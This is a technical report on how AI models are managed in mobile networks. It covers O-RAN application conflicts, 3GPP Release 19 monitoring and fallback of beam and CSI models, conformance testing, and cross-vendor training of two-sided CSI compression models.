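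6. The base station's computers pass each change to the radio unit at the antennas. The cell uses less power, but its beams become wider and weaker, and phones at its edge may slow down.
7. The operator collects the night's energy use and user speeds over O1. If the savings are too small or the speeds too low, it can have the model retrained.

Up to six companies could have supplied the rApp, the xApp, the two controllers, the base station's software and the radio unit. If phones slow down, the fault could lie in the forecast, the policy, the xApp's choice or the way the radio unit applied it. The operator has to find out which, and know which version of the model was running at the time. Chih-Lin I and colleagues point out that this needs checking after every update and every return to an older version.

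### When two applications disagree

The operator might also use an rApp from another supplier to protect service quality. On a concert night, this rApp predicts heavy traffic and requests all 64 channels, while the energy-saving rApp, whose model underestimates concert traffic, requests 16. The result depends on how the two requests reach the cell.

Both rApps could use R1 to write the setting directly into the base station's configuration. The platform returns a status for each request, or a failure and its cause. The check for "conflicts" in the R1 principles applies when an rApp registers a service that it offers to others, not when it changes a cell. Unless the platform's vendor has added another check, the later request overwrites the earlier one. Each rApp may then detect that its setting has gone and write it again, so the cell switches back and forth and performs worse than it would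 have with either setting. The simplest protection is to give only one of the rApps permission to change the setting.

If the rApps use A1 policies instead, the faster controller has to reconcile them. The R1 procedure for creating a policy checks whether the controller supports the policy's type, but does not compare the policy with those already in place. An rApp can subscribe to its policy's status, which is either "enforced" or "not enforced", so its supplier can design it to stop relying on the setting when the policy is not enforced.

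Two xApps can also send opposite requests over E2. O-RAN's architecture for the faster controller provides for this with a function called conflict mitigation, and distinguishes three situations:

- A direct conflict occurs when two xApps request different values for the same setting. The controller can detect it before either request reaches the base station.
- An indirect conflict involves different settings that affect the same result. One xApp might reduce a cell's channels while another changes the handover rules to send more phones to that cell. The controller can anticipate this only if somebody has told it that the two settings are related.
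- In an implicit conflict, nobody knew of the relationship. The operator sees it afterwards, if at all, as an unexplained fall in performance.

An xApp can ask the controller for guidance before it sends a request, and the controller can then approve the request, block it or suggest a change. The O-RAN Alliance reports that the latest edition of the architecture improves these guidance services. The interface does not specify which request should take priority. For the concert, a sensible rule would prioritize service quality whenever users' speeds fall below the operator's minimum, and energy saving at other times. The operator has to decide on that rule and have it built into the controller. If the operator relies on the controller's default instead, the controller's vendor decides how to resolve conflicts between its competitors' products.

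### The evidence on mixing suppliers

O-RAN had 21 Open Testing and Integration Centres in 2026, according to Chih-Lin I and colleagues. The centres test whether individual products meet the specifications and whether combinations of products work together. They also host PlugFests, where companies connect their equipment and software. Some PlugFests have included energy-saving applications on the RICs. Centres in Singapore and Japan obtained consistent results when they tested the same model of radio unit.

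This is good evidence that products from different companies can work together, and that two laboratories can agree on whether a radio unit complies. But the laboratories agreed about the link to the radio unit, which leaves much less room for interpretation than a model's behaviour. A PlugFest also tests a combination of products at one point in time, with the suppliers taking part, while an operator needs the combination to keep working after each supplier changes its software.

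The amount of retesting grows quickly as an operator adds suppliers. An operator that buys radio units from three companies, base-station software from two and faster controllers from two has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If every product receives two updates a year, each combination changes six times, so testing every change takes 72 tests a year. A single supplier's products would need only six tests, which the supplier would normally run. Automated testing and shared certificates can reduce the burden, but somebody still has to pay for the testing. The sceptics' main argument is that an operator that stops depending on one vendor must integrate the products itself or pay another company to do it.

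Operators' experience with open RAN is mixed. Chih-Lin I and colleagues cite DISH, which built a new 5G network on open RAN in the United States, and Vodafone, which introduced it into an existing network. DISH is no longer a good example for advocates, because its network, the best-known American one built on open RAN, did not last as an independent network. In August 2025 DISH's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to rely on AT&T's network to serve its mobile customers. The US regulator had been questioning EchoStar's use of its spectrum, so the sale does not show that the technology failed.

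AT&T's programme shows why it is hard to establish what share of sites mix vendors. In December 2023 AT&T announced a contract with Ericsson worth up to about $14 billion, and a target of carrying 70% of its wireless traffic over "open-capable" equipment by late 2026. Open-capable equipment can connect to another company's products, but it counts towards the target even if every part of a site comes from Ericsson. The option to use other suppliers may still help AT&T, for example when it negotiates prices. But a count of open RAN sites will exaggerate how much mixing takes place if it does not separate mixed sites from those that are only open-capable.

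On operators' economics, Chih-Lin I and colleagues conclude only that the economic case for sharing computing equipment depends on each operator's workloads, performance needs and mix of suppliers. The most useful figures would be the proportion of open RAN sites with equipment from more than one vendor, and the cost of integrating such a site compared with a single-vendor one. They give neither, although their article favours O-RAN's approach and Chih-Lin I works for China Mobile, one of O-RAN's founders. They also note that European operators still regard moving software between different accelerator chips as a technical priority, which suggests that it is not yet easy.

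The case for third-party applications is stronger than the case for mixing radio equipment. An operator can add an rApp to a network whose base stations all come from one vendor, and remove it if it performs poorly. The operator then has far fewer combinations to test, but still depends on that vendor to make the necessary measurements and settings available.

### Where AI would sit in the 6G core

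3GPP has not yet chosen among its three designs for the 6G core network, which would put AI inside the existing functions, in a separate domain or in agents. Its architecture study is due to end on 3 March 2027, and the study's report was still a draft, version 0.9.0, in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Huawei Outlines AI-Native Core as 3GPP 6G Report Remains Draft* (2026). The consequences for supervision described here are therefore inferred from the general designs and could change when 3GPP writes the details.

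Putting AI inside each network function would be closest to present practice. For example, the vendor of the function that manages data sessions would also supply the model that helps manage them. An operator could switch off that model and leave the others running, provided the function kept a conventional method for managing sessions. However, the operator would have to go to each vendor to inspect its models, and would have no complete list of models unless 3GPP required every function to report to a common catalogue. Li and colleagues criticise 5G for a similar arrangement in the radio network, where 3GPP added AI to an architecture designed without it. But the analyst Téral expects 6G to be an evolution of existing networks, which would favour the design that changes least (Tomás, 2026, *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*).

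A separate AI domain would gather models and their data in one part of the core and supply predictions to the rest. In October 2026, Huawei proposed a similar "Data & AI Plane" beside the control plane, which handles signalling, and the user plane, which carries users' traffic. The operator could list models, record their versions and stop them in one place, and a regulator would know where to find them. But the domain's supplier would see data from across the network, and might be the only company able to explain what the models were doing. Stopping the whole domain would affect every function that relied on it, so each function would need its own fallback.

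Agents would be harder to supervise in either place. An agent receives a goal, such as restoring service in a district, and chooses which functions to call and in what order. A record of its model's accuracy would be little help in judging whether those steps were appropriate. The operator would need a log of the agent's actions and limits on what it may do, and a way to stop a task halfway, because switching off the agent's model would not reverse the settings it had already changed or recall work it had passed to another company's agent.

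For the radio network, Chih-Lin I and colleagues propose that outside agents enter through a gateway at the edge of the operator's control, and that software inside base stations receive operating limits in advance. A core network built on the same principle would let an operator block an agent at the gateway without help from the agent's maker. The operator would have much less control over an agent built into a vendor's network function, because that agent would never pass through the gateway.

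## Monitoring a live model and switching it off

A model can pass all its tests and still be wrong for the place where it is running. When a phone's owner walks into a station hall, ordering a retrained model through the management system would take far too long, so the base station has to rely on the fast track. 3GPP studied that track in TR 38.843 and turned part of the study into specifications in Release 19.

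Those specifications cover three uses: beam prediction, CSI prediction and positioning. Beam prediction models can run in the phone or the base station. *AI/ML for Mobile Networks* (2026) notes that Release 19 includes both predicting some beams from others and predicting beams ahead of time. For CSI prediction, 3GPP supports only models in the phone. Positioning models estimate where the phone is, for example by recognising the pattern of radio signals at a location.

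### The control loop

3GPP's *R2 input to TR 38.843* (2023), a late draft of the study, divides the work among five logical functions. Each is a job that a vendor can place in the phone, the base station or a separate server.

| Function | What it does | What it sends on |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers measurements | Data for training, monitoring and inference |
| Model training | Trains, validates and tests models | Finished models, to storage |
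| Model storage | Keeps the models | A model, to the inference function |
| Inference | Runs the model | Predictions |
| Management | Checks predictions against monitoring data and decides what to do | Instructions to inference, requests for retraining |

In the station hall, the inference function predicts that beam 12 will be strongest, but measurements from the data-collection function show that beam 27 is stronger. After several such errors, the management function signals the inference function to switch to another model or stop. It can also send a retraining request, but that goes to the slow track.

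Release 19 also gives the network control over training data. A base station can have phones log radio measurements to train the network's models. A phone stops logging when its memory for the log is full. It can also report that its battery is low, and the network should then cancel the logging. For models in the phone, 3GPP's *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (2025) lets the network control whether a phone may request the test signals it needs for training. The network can grant or withdraw these signals at any time.

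### Managing a function or a model

TR 38.843 describes two ways for the network to manage a model inside a phone. In functionality-based management, the network can turn a function such as beam prediction on or off, but it may not be able to identify which model the phone is using or how many it has for that function. In model-ID-based management, each model has an identifier that the network recognises, and the network or the phone can use it to activate, deactivate or switch individual models.

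Suppose a chip maker distributes a faulty beam model to some of its phones. With model identifiers, an operator could find that all the failing phones run the same model, block it and report it to the chip maker. Without them, the operator could only turn off beam prediction in the phones that perform badly.

An identifier may not show which model a phone is running, however. Under the 2023 draft, an identifier can refer to a "logical" model, and the phone maker decides which actual model or models that corresponds to. A chip maker could replace the weights and keep the identifier. Companies would also need a way to register models, either beforehand or over the air, and to keep the register up to date for every type of phone. The draft states that the study does not imply that identifying models is necessary.

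According to *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (2026), the Release 19 work item called for signalling for "functionality/model" selection, activation, switching and fallback, wording that allowed management by functionality or by model. The procedures 3GPP then wrote into TS 38.300, its overall description of the 5G radio network, manage functionalities. They define an AI functionality as a set of inference settings, such as which beams to measure and which to predict, and include no step in which a phone identifies its models.

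This leaves the choice of model to the phone. Ericsson's *How we’re solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow’s AI-driven networks* describes a phone with several beam models, trained for different speeds, places or networks. Once the base station has activated the function, the phone monitors the models and switches to the best one. Ericsson favours this arrangement, partly because storing and managing models for many types of phone would burden the network. Ericsson makes base stations, so it would bear some of that burden. However, the base station's record of past performance may combine the results of two models without showing when the phone switched between them.

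### How a phone reports that a function is usable

For a conventional feature, a phone tells the base station that it supports the feature, and the base station turns it on. AI features need another step because a phone that supports beam prediction may still be unable to use it in its current cell. Its model may have been trained on data from cells with differently shaped beams, the right model may not be stored on the phone, or the phone may be short of battery or computing power. Ericsson says that it proposed the extra step, called applicability reporting, and that 3GPP adopted it.

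In TS 38.300, 3GPP sets out the procedure as follows:

1. The base station asks what the phone supports, and the phone lists its AI functionalities.
2. The base station sends the settings for a functionality. It may add an associated ID, a label that stands for conditions on the network's side.
3. The phone checks the label, its own internal conditions and whether it has a suitable model.
4. The phone reports which functionalities are applicable. It can ask the base station to withdraw the settings for the others.
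5. If the settings call for predictions at regular intervals, the phone activates the functionality itself once it has reported it as applicable. Otherwise the base station starts the predictions with a short command.
6. If the situation changes later, the phone can send an update.

The associated ID is a label that lets a phone recognise familiar conditions without the network vendor having to describe its antennas. For example, a model trained on measurements from cells labelled 507 should also suit other cells labelled 507. 3GPP's radio-protocol group chose a 24-bit label, giving about 16.8 million values, and agreed that within one operator's network each value may refer only to the same or similar beam deployments. The same value can mean something different in another operator's network. The label is also optional, and if the base station leaves it out, the phone maker decides how the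 phone determines whether its model applies.

The label is reliable only if the operator keeps accurate records. If engineers adjust a cell's beams but leave the old label in place, phones will keep reporting that their models apply. A label tied to the beams also stays the same when the surroundings change, such as when a new building blocks a street.

When an active functionality stops being applicable, the phone informs the base station instead of turning the functionality off itself. TS 38.300 says the base station "should" then deactivate the functionality or withdraw its settings. Because "should" is only a recommendation, a base station could comply with the specification and still use predictions that the phone has reported as unsuitable. Leaving deactivation to the base station prevents the phone from stopping by itself, which might leave the base station waiting for predictions.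 The phone also keeps the settings until the base station withdraws them, so if the functionality becomes applicable again, the phone can report this without receiving the settings a second time.

When a phone moves between cells, there is a short gap before the new base station knows whether its settings are applicable. Those settings can reach the phone in the message that orders the move, but the phone reports whether they are applicable only after the move is complete. The old base station can pass on what it has learned about the phone, but that information concerns the old base station's own settings.

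### Measuring beam predictions

Performance monitoring checks whether a model works in practice, which applicability only predicts. If the model is in the base station, the base station calculates the performance measure from the phone's ordinary measurements. If the model is in the phone, 3GPP lets the base station choose to receive either the phone's measurements or a score the phone has calculated from them. A score takes less airtime to send, but the base station cannot recalculate it, and the software that produced it comes from the phone side, as the model does.

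Huang and colleagues give the accuracy measure that TR 38.843 defines for beam prediction. The management function calculates the share of the N most recent monitoring intervals in which the model succeeded. An interval counts as a success if at least one of the M strongest measured beams is among the K beams that the model ranked highest.

The score depends considerably on K and M. If there are 32 beams and the model may name four (K = 4), random guessing would include the strongest beam 12.5% of the time. If naming either of the two strongest beams is enough (M = 2), that rises to about 24%. Two vendors' accuracy figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same K and M.

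The window length N determines how quickly and how reliably the network can react. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will score 70% or less in about 7% of ten-interval windows by chance. A window of 100 intervals would almost never produce such a false alarm, but it takes ten times as long to fill.

### Measuring channel predictions

CSI prediction needs a different measure because its output is a direction, which is rarely exactly right or exactly wrong. To aim its signal, a base station uses a precoder, a list of numbers that sets the strength and timing of the signal from each antenna. The squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS) shows how closely the predicted precoder, w̃, agrees with the true one, w:

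$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{|\tilde{w}^{H} w|^{2}}{\|\tilde{w}\|^{2}\,\|w\|^{2}}$$

For real numbers, the top of the fraction is the squared dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries, adding the results and squaring the sum. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the two lists' lengths, so only their directions matter. The H handles complex numbers, which engineers use to represent timing. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for directions at right angles.

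Suppose there are two antennas, the true direction is (1, 0) and the predicted direction is (0.9, 0.436).

- The dot product is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.436 = 0.9, and its square is 0.81.
- The squared length of the true direction is 1² + 0² = 1.
- The squared length of the predicted direction is 0.9² + 0.436² = 0.81 + 0.19 = 1.
- The SGCS is 0.81 / (1 × 1) = 0.81.

An SGCS of 0.81 means that the predicted direction is about 26 degrees off. With one receiving antenna and no interference, a phone would then receive 81% of the signal power that perfect aim would deliver.

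A high SGCS doesn't show that the model is useful. If the phone is lying on a table, its channel hardly changes, so the last conventional report might score 0.97 and the model 0.96. In a fast car, the model might score only 0.60 but still be useful, because the last conventional report might score 0.30 (all these figures are invented). A summary of company proposals that 3GPP's testing group discussed in November 2025 therefore includes a second score, for the most recent report made without prediction. The model would have to beat this score by a minimum margin, which could differ between pedestrians and fast-moving users.

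TR 38.843 measures positioning accuracy by the horizontal error that 90% of estimates do not exceed. Calculating this error requires the phone's true location, which the network usually lacks, so the measure is much easier to use in a simulation than in a live network.

### The cost of monitoring

Checking whether a model chose the best beam requires measuring the beams that the model was meant to let the network skip. Suppose a base station has 64 beams and the model needs measurements of only 16, which saves 75% of the measurements. If the base station sweeps all 64 beams every tenth time to check the model, ten rounds take 9 × 16 + 64 = 208 measurements instead of 640, and the saving falls to 67.5%.

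The table extends the example to other schedules. It assumes one round of measurements every 20 milliseconds and a window of 20 checks.

| Full sweep | Measurements saved | Time to collect 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd round | 37.5% | 0.8 seconds |
| Every 10th round | 67.5% | 4 seconds |
| Every 100th round | 74.3% | 40 seconds |

A phone user can walk from the street into a station hall in about four seconds. A sweep every hundredth round adds almost no overhead, but it would leave their phone with a bad model for most of a minute.

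The base station can take fewer measurements by checking only the beams that the model recommends. If the model recommends four, each round takes 20 measurements instead of 64, about 69% fewer, and every round provides some evidence. The measurements show whether the recommended beams are as strong as predicted, but not whether an unmeasured beam would have been better, which is the error that the accuracy measure is meant to count. Huang and colleagues regard balancing good monitoring against low overhead as an unsolved design problem. 3GPP specifies how to configure the measurements, and the base station's vendor has to choose the schedule.

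### Who decides what to do

In response to a score, the management function can let the model continue, switch to another model, deactivate the model, or fall back to the conventional method. Deactivation and fallback happen together in practice, since a base station that turns off beam prediction has to start sweeping its beams again.

The 2023 draft left open whether the network or the phone would decide. The network could decide by itself or at the phone's request. The phone could decide under conditions set by the network, or independently, with or without reporting what it had done. In Release 19, the network decides, except when the choice is between a phone's own models.

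| Decision | Model in the base station | Model in the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model suit present conditions? | Base station | Phone, which reports the answer |
| When to monitor | Base station | Base station |
| Calculating the score | Base station | Phone or base station |
| Deactivating or falling back | Base station, without telling the phone | Base station |
| Switching between models for the same function | Base station | Phone, in Ericsson's account |

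The monitoring clause of TS 38.300 requires the base station to make "management decisions based on the performance monitoring results", but it sets no minimum score and no deadline for acting on a low one. Vendors choose their own rules, so if an operator buys base stations from two vendors, one vendor's stations could turn off beam prediction at 80% accuracy and the other's at 60%, and both would comply.

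A simple threshold can also cause oscillation. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* points out that once monitoring directly triggers action, the measurement, decision rule, signal and change of model form a closed loop. A phone near the entrance of the station hall might switch back and forth between two models, or a model and ordinary measurement, and each change would take time and signalling. One of the proposals from November 2025 was to act only after several bad windows in a row, and to end the response only after several good ones. In the earlier example, where one window in fourteen gave a false alarm, waiting for two bad windows would cut false alarms to about one in 200. It would also double the time needed to detect a real failure.

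The right response also depends on why the predictions got worse. A weak radio signal degrades CSI predictions even when the model still describes the channel correctly. Huang and colleagues note that a controller has to distinguish this from a mismatch between the model and its surroundings. Replacing the model would not strengthen the signal, and a weak signal would degrade the conventional method too.

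### Drift that the score does not reveal

Huang and colleagues also simulated a case in which the score moves in the wrong direction. They trained a CSI model for each of two standard simulated settings: Urban Micro, where base stations are typically below the rooftops, and Urban Macro, where they are above them. The simulation then changed from Urban Micro to Urban Macro. A controller that switched to the Urban Macro model achieved an SGCS about 10% higher than a system that kept the Urban Micro model.

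The old model's score could still rise after the change, because the Urban Macro channel is simpler and easier to handle. Suppose the old model scored 0.80 before the change and 0.82 after it, while the right model would have scored 0.90. An alarm set at 0.75 would not go off, and an engineer watching the score would see an improvement. Comparing the model with conventional reports might not reveal the mismatch either, since a mismatched model can still beat them.

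The 10% figure is close to a best case, because the controller had a model trained for exactly the new conditions and a real network may have none that fits. The experiment also used CSI compression, which needs a pair of models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the single models of Release 19. The finding about the score is more general, because any measure of output quality depends on how good the model is and how hard the task is, and a change of surroundings can alter both.

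Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's input too. If the measurements entering the model no longer resemble its training data, the controller has reason to suspect the model even while its score looks good. The same comparison could help the controller find a better stored model. It requires no extra beam sweeps because the model already receives these measurements. But unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to bad predictions, so a controller that reacted to every change would sometimes discard a model that was working well. According to Huang and colleagues, 3GPP has so far focused mostly on monitoring output. Applicability reporting fills part of the gap, since a new associated ID can signal a possible problem to the phone before any prediction fails.

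### Testing the phones

A base station that relies on a phone's predictions needs some assurance that they are accurate. 3GPP's working group RAN4 writes the performance requirements for phones, and laboratories need conformance tests to check that phones meet them. The core Release 19 specifications were complete in 2025, but Huang and colleagues report that work on performance and phone conformance continues through 2026.

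RAN4 decided much of what the tests would contain at its February 2026 meeting in Gothenburg. The table is based on the draft agreements in 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026) and the discussion in 3GPP's *Rel-19 AI/ML ad-hoc meeting minutes* (2026).

| Use | Planned test | Left out or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| CSI prediction | A performance ratio, γ, of 2.2 | Any accuracy requirement for monitoring |
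| Predicting beams from other beams | 32 beams predicted from 8 measured ones | The required accuracy, still in dispute |
| Predicting beams ahead of time | None | Everything |
| Positioning by the phone | Delay in reporting a position | Accuracy of the position, delay in monitoring |

In 3GPP's established tests of channel reports, γ is the data rate when the base station follows the phone's reports, divided by the data rate when it aims at random. If γ means the same here, a phone passes if its predictions make transmission 2.2 times as fast as random aiming would. Passing would show that the predictions contain useful information, but not that they are better than conventional reports, which is the reason for using a model.

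RAN4 also agreed to test CSI prediction in a second simulated channel, so that a model tuned to the first one would not pass automatically. The new channel is labelled 300-20, which by 3GPP's convention means that movement shifts the signal's frequency by up to 20 hertz. At a common 5G frequency of 3.5 gigahertz, that corresponds to about 6 km/h, a brisk walk. The additional tests therefore provide little evidence about phones in cars, where channel reports go out of date fastest.

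Beam prediction caused more disagreement. Companies had simplified the channel model to make it practical to imitate a radio environment in a laboratory. Only one company had submitted a comparison with the original model, and one of the options before the meeting included the caveat that phones might perform better in the test than in the field. Apple doubted that the simulated channel would be random enough to support an accuracy requirement. Qualcomm proposed simulating both the original conditions and the test conditions and basing the requirement on the worse result. vivo pointed to earlier accuracy requirements that 3GPP had set despite similar difficulties. Several companies warned that too wide a tolerance would make the requirement very loose and the feature less valuable. The group planned to settle the channel model at its next meeting.

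They did agree on part of the method. The phone's orientation stays fixed during each run and changes between runs, and the laboratory combines the results. They also defined a relative error for predicted signal strength. If a phone predicts that one beam is 3 decibels weaker than the strongest beam it reports, and the real difference is 2 decibels, the error is 1 decibel. An error that shifts all the predictions equally cancels out, which is reasonable because the base station mainly needs to know which beam is stronger.

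Ericsson's delegate described the planned positioning test as "only testing delay". A phone could pass it by reporting a wrong position quickly enough. Qualcomm and Ericsson also opposed limits on how long positioning monitoring may take, arguing that the core specifications were already closed. The meeting adopted no limits.

The most serious omission is an accuracy requirement for monitoring. In August 2025, 3GPP's testing group agreed to introduce requirements for the form of CSI monitoring in which the phone calculates the score, but the draft agreements of February 2026 ruled out an accuracy metric for monitoring in Release 19. The base station may therefore use an SGCS calculated by the phone to decide whether to keep the phone's model. Certification tests, which enforce the specifications, cannot check that score because 3GPP has set no accuracy requirement for it.

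## Pairing models that different companies trained

Each Release 19 model runs entirely on one side of the air interface. CSI compression splits the work between two models, an encoder in the phone and a decoder in the base station. A chip maker usually trains the encoder and a network vendor the decoder, and neither wants to show its model to the other. 3GPP studied such two-sided models in Releases 18 and 19 and is writing specifications for them in Release 20.

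### Why a message format is not enough

Conventional channel reports use a codebook, a published set of possible precoders. The phone sends the number of the entry that fits best, and the base station looks up that entry. Any phone works with any base station because 3GPP has defined what every number means.

Training an AI encoder and decoder together determines what the encoder's messages mean. Suppose the encoder produces 64 numbers between 0 and 1, rounds each to 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8, and sends two bits for each, making 128 bits. 3GPP can standardise the length of the message, the order of the numbers and the rounding, but it cannot define in advance what 3/8 in the seventeenth position means for the channel. If two engineers train the same design on the same data but start from different random weights, they will usually end up with different codes. One engineer's decoder would accept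 the other's 128 bits as a valid message but reconstruct the wrong precoder.

The number of companies makes pairing harder. *Fueling the Next Quantum Leap in Cellular Networks* (2021) pointed out that a base station's decoder must match the encoders of many phone vendors, and that a separate decoder for each was not feasible. Five chip makers and four network vendors, for example, would form 20 pairs, and a chip maker that retrained its encoder could break four of them.

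### Joint and separate training

In Release 18, 3GPP sorted the possible forms of cooperation into three types.

In Type 1, one company trains both halves and hands one of them over. According to *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026), this is simple and needs few resources, but the pair adapts poorly after deployment. A phone also has to run a network vendor's encoder, or a base station has to run a chip maker's decoder. Ericsson objects to training phone models on the network side because these models depend on each device's hardware and software, so one model would not suit every phone.

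In Type 2, each company keeps its own half, but they train the two halves together. The chip maker's server encodes a batch of examples and sends the messages to the network vendor's server, which decodes them and measures the error. The vendor's server then sends back gradients, numbers that show how the messages should change to reduce the error. Both companies adjust their weights and repeat the process over many batches. Neither has to reveal its weights, but they must coordinate their computers and schedules each time they train or retrain the pair. 3GPP gave the study of this type low priority.

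In Type 3, one company trains first and gives the other enough information to train a matching half later. *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes this as more practical than either form of joint training. The Release 19 studies focused on Type 3, and Huang and colleagues say that Type 1 needed little interface design anyway.

Most academic research still uses Type 1 because it is easier to implement. Many published accuracy figures therefore come from an arrangement that competing vendors are unlikely to adopt.

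### What separate training costs

Training the two halves of a model separately loses some accuracy. 3GPP's *FL summary # 1 for inter-vendor training collaboration* (2025) quotes the simulation results from TR 38.843 for one network vendor paired with one chip maker, with the network side training first. When the network side shared its messages after rounding, three contributors found losses of up to 1.02% compared with joint training, and three others found 1.46% to 5.1%. When it shared them before rounding, two contributors found losses of no more than 0.1% and one found 2.03%. Losses were generally larger when the two halves used different kinds of neural network.

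Nokia and Qualcomm have tested separate training on real equipment. Korpi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. Qualcomm trained an encoder together with a "proxy" decoder, which it used only for training.
2. It ran hundreds of thousands of channel samples through the encoder and recorded each precoder with its message.
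3. It gave Nokia these records and the table for interpreting the rounded values, but no weights or model design.
4. Nokia trained its own decoder to turn the messages back into precoders.

Nokia used two encoders. One was a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, and the other was a transformer, the type behind most language models. Nokia first trained a separate decoder for each encoder, then trained one shared decoder for both, with an extra input to identify which encoder had produced the message. The table shows the average SGCS, where 1 is a perfect match.

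| Encoder | Qualcomm's jointly trained pair | Nokia's dedicated decoder | Nokia's shared decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.806 |
| Transformer | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.816 |

Separate training lowered the score by less than 0.4% on average, and sharing a decoder raised the loss to about 1%. Losses were larger on the weaker of the four data streams that the base station could send at once. For the weakest stream, the transformer's score fell from 0.683 to 0.665 with the dedicated decoder, a loss of 2.6%. All these results are for a compression ratio of 28, which reduced 71,680 bits to 2,560 every 10 milliseconds.

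The shared decoder is a promising way to match many phones, since a base station would not have to store a separate decoder for each chip maker and switch between them. But Qualcomm made both encoders, so the experiment only imitated a network with several chip makers. Korpi and colleagues call for tests with a wider range of designs.

The companies also tested the system over the air at Nokia's site in Murray Hill, New Jersey. The radio unit was in a fifth-floor window above a car park, and the phone was in a stationary or slow-moving vehicle. Across ten locations, compression with the transformer encoder raised download speeds by 62% to 68% on average, depending on the training data. Gains at individual locations ranged from 28% to 100%.

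These gains are relative to Type I reporting, a simple 5G codebook. The conventional system also used one precoder for the whole frequency band, whereas the AI system used a separate one for each part of the band. Korpi and colleagues say this difference might inflate the gains, though they don't consider it a major factor. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) explains that 3GPP's Release 19 study used a more detailed codebook, enhanced Type II, as the benchmark. An operator that already uses the better codebook should expect a smaller improvement. The same applies to the gains of 15% to 95% in Nokia's summary of its work with Qualcomm, which are also relative to Type I. Rohde & Schwarz's *ML-based CSI-RS feedback enhancements* reports a 51% gain over "standard 5G" from another cross-vendor trial.

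The Murray Hill article was written entirely by Nokia and Qualcomm employees. Its experiment is good evidence that two willing companies can pair their models without revealing them. It is weaker evidence of what would happen among a dozen competitors with different designs and schedules.

### Training against a published reference

3GPP has kept two directions for Release 20. One is a fully standardised reference model, which Huang and colleagues call Direction I and 3GPP's papers call Direction C. The other is an exchange of information between companies, which Huang and colleagues call Direction II and 3GPP's papers call Direction A. Direction A has two options, 3a-1 for encoder parameters and 4-1 for datasets.

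| | Reference model | Parameter exchange | Dataset exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 3GPP standardises | A complete model, including its weights | The structure of an encoder | The format and content of the dataset |
| What the network side supplies | Nothing | Weights for that encoder | Precoders and the matching messages |
| Leading 3GPP group | RAN4 | RAN4 | RAN1 |

With a reference model, the companies do not need to exchange anything:

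1. 3GPP publishes a reference encoder, a reference decoder, or both, with all their weights.
2. The chip maker connects its own encoder to the reference decoder. It trains the encoder and leaves the decoder's weights fixed.
3. The network vendor trains its own decoder against the fixed reference encoder in the same way.
4. The finished encoder and decoder work together in the network.

This approach can fail because the two commercial models have never trained together. The chip maker's encoder might learn to send messages that the reference decoder reconstructs well but the reference encoder would never produce. The network vendor's decoder would not have been trained on such messages. A reference encoder and decoder can therefore work well together and still be a poor basis for other companies' products.

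### Exchanging a dataset or parameters

In a dataset exchange, the network side goes first:

1. The network vendor trains a decoder together with an encoder of its own.
2. It runs many precoders, called target CSI, through this encoder and records the resulting messages, called CSI feedback.
3. It sends the pairs to the chip maker with an identifier and a performance target.
4. The chip maker either trains a stand-in decoder on the pairs and then trains its encoder against that decoder, or trains its encoder directly to imitate the recorded messages.
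5. It checks the encoder against the performance target before installing it in phones.

The two training methods in step 4 need different targets. A chip maker with a stand-in decoder can compare precoders, so it can use SGCS. A chip maker that trains its encoder to imitate recorded messages can use normalised mean squared error (NMSE). This is the squared difference between the encoder's message and the recorded one, divided by the squared size of the recorded one. If the recorded message is (0.5, 0.5) and the new encoder produces (0.6, 0.4), the NMSE is (0.01 + 0.01) / (0.25 + 0.25), or 4%. NMSE is easier to calculate but less informative, because it counts an error in an unimportant part of the message as heavily as one that spoils the beam. In October 2025, twelve companies wanted the dataset to include targets for both measures, six wanted only SGCS and three wanted only NMSE.

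Companies also disagreed about whether to record messages before or after rounding. Fifteen preferred unrounded values because they are more precise, and twelve preferred rounded values because they make smaller files. The moderator, from Apple, proposed unrounded values, partly because file size matters little when the dataset does not travel over the air.

Parameter exchange replaces the examples with an encoder. 3GPP specifies the encoder's structure, and the network side sends the weights. The chip maker can then rebuild the encoder, run channel data through it and train its own encoder to produce similar messages. The Release 20 work item excludes sharing target CSI with the parameters, so the chip maker has to get the channel data elsewhere. The network vendor reveals the weights of one encoder but keeps its decoder private.

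The Murray Hill experiment ran in the opposite order, with the phone side trained first. Korpi and colleagues expect similar accuracy in either order, but they note a practical advantage to training the decoder first, since a chip maker can later retrain its encoder without changing the decoder. The order also determines who chooses the code. In 3GPP's dataset exchange, the network vendor chooses it, and every chip maker has to learn it.

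The dataset or parameters must also reach the chip maker's training server. 3GPP's *Moderator's summary for AI 9.3.1.3* (2025) describes a study of two routes from the base station, one through the management system and one through the core network. The server could belong to the operator or be outside its network. The issue is similar to the dispute over training data from phones, except that the data travels in the opposite direction.

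### Confirming that two models match

A phone that moves between networks may encounter decoders based on different reference models or datasets. Each reference model or dataset therefore has an associated ID, which 3GPP's drafts on dataset exchange call a pairing ID. If an encoder and decoder have the same ID, their makers trained them from the same reference model, dataset or set of parameters.

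3GPP's *FL summary 1 on CSI compression via two-sided model* (2026) explains that the work item allows 3GPP to reuse the applicability procedure from Release 19. The base station would send the ID, and the phone would check whether it had a suitable encoder and report the result. If it did not, the base station would use a conventional codebook. In the Murray Hill prototype, the phone instead sent an encoder ID with each message, and the base station used the ID to decode the message correctly.

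A matching ID shows two models have a common origin, but not that they work well together. A chip maker could train an encoder badly on the right dataset and still give it the right ID. The network therefore also needs conformance tests and live monitoring. Monitoring is harder for a pair than for a single model because the phone has no access to the reconstructed precoder.

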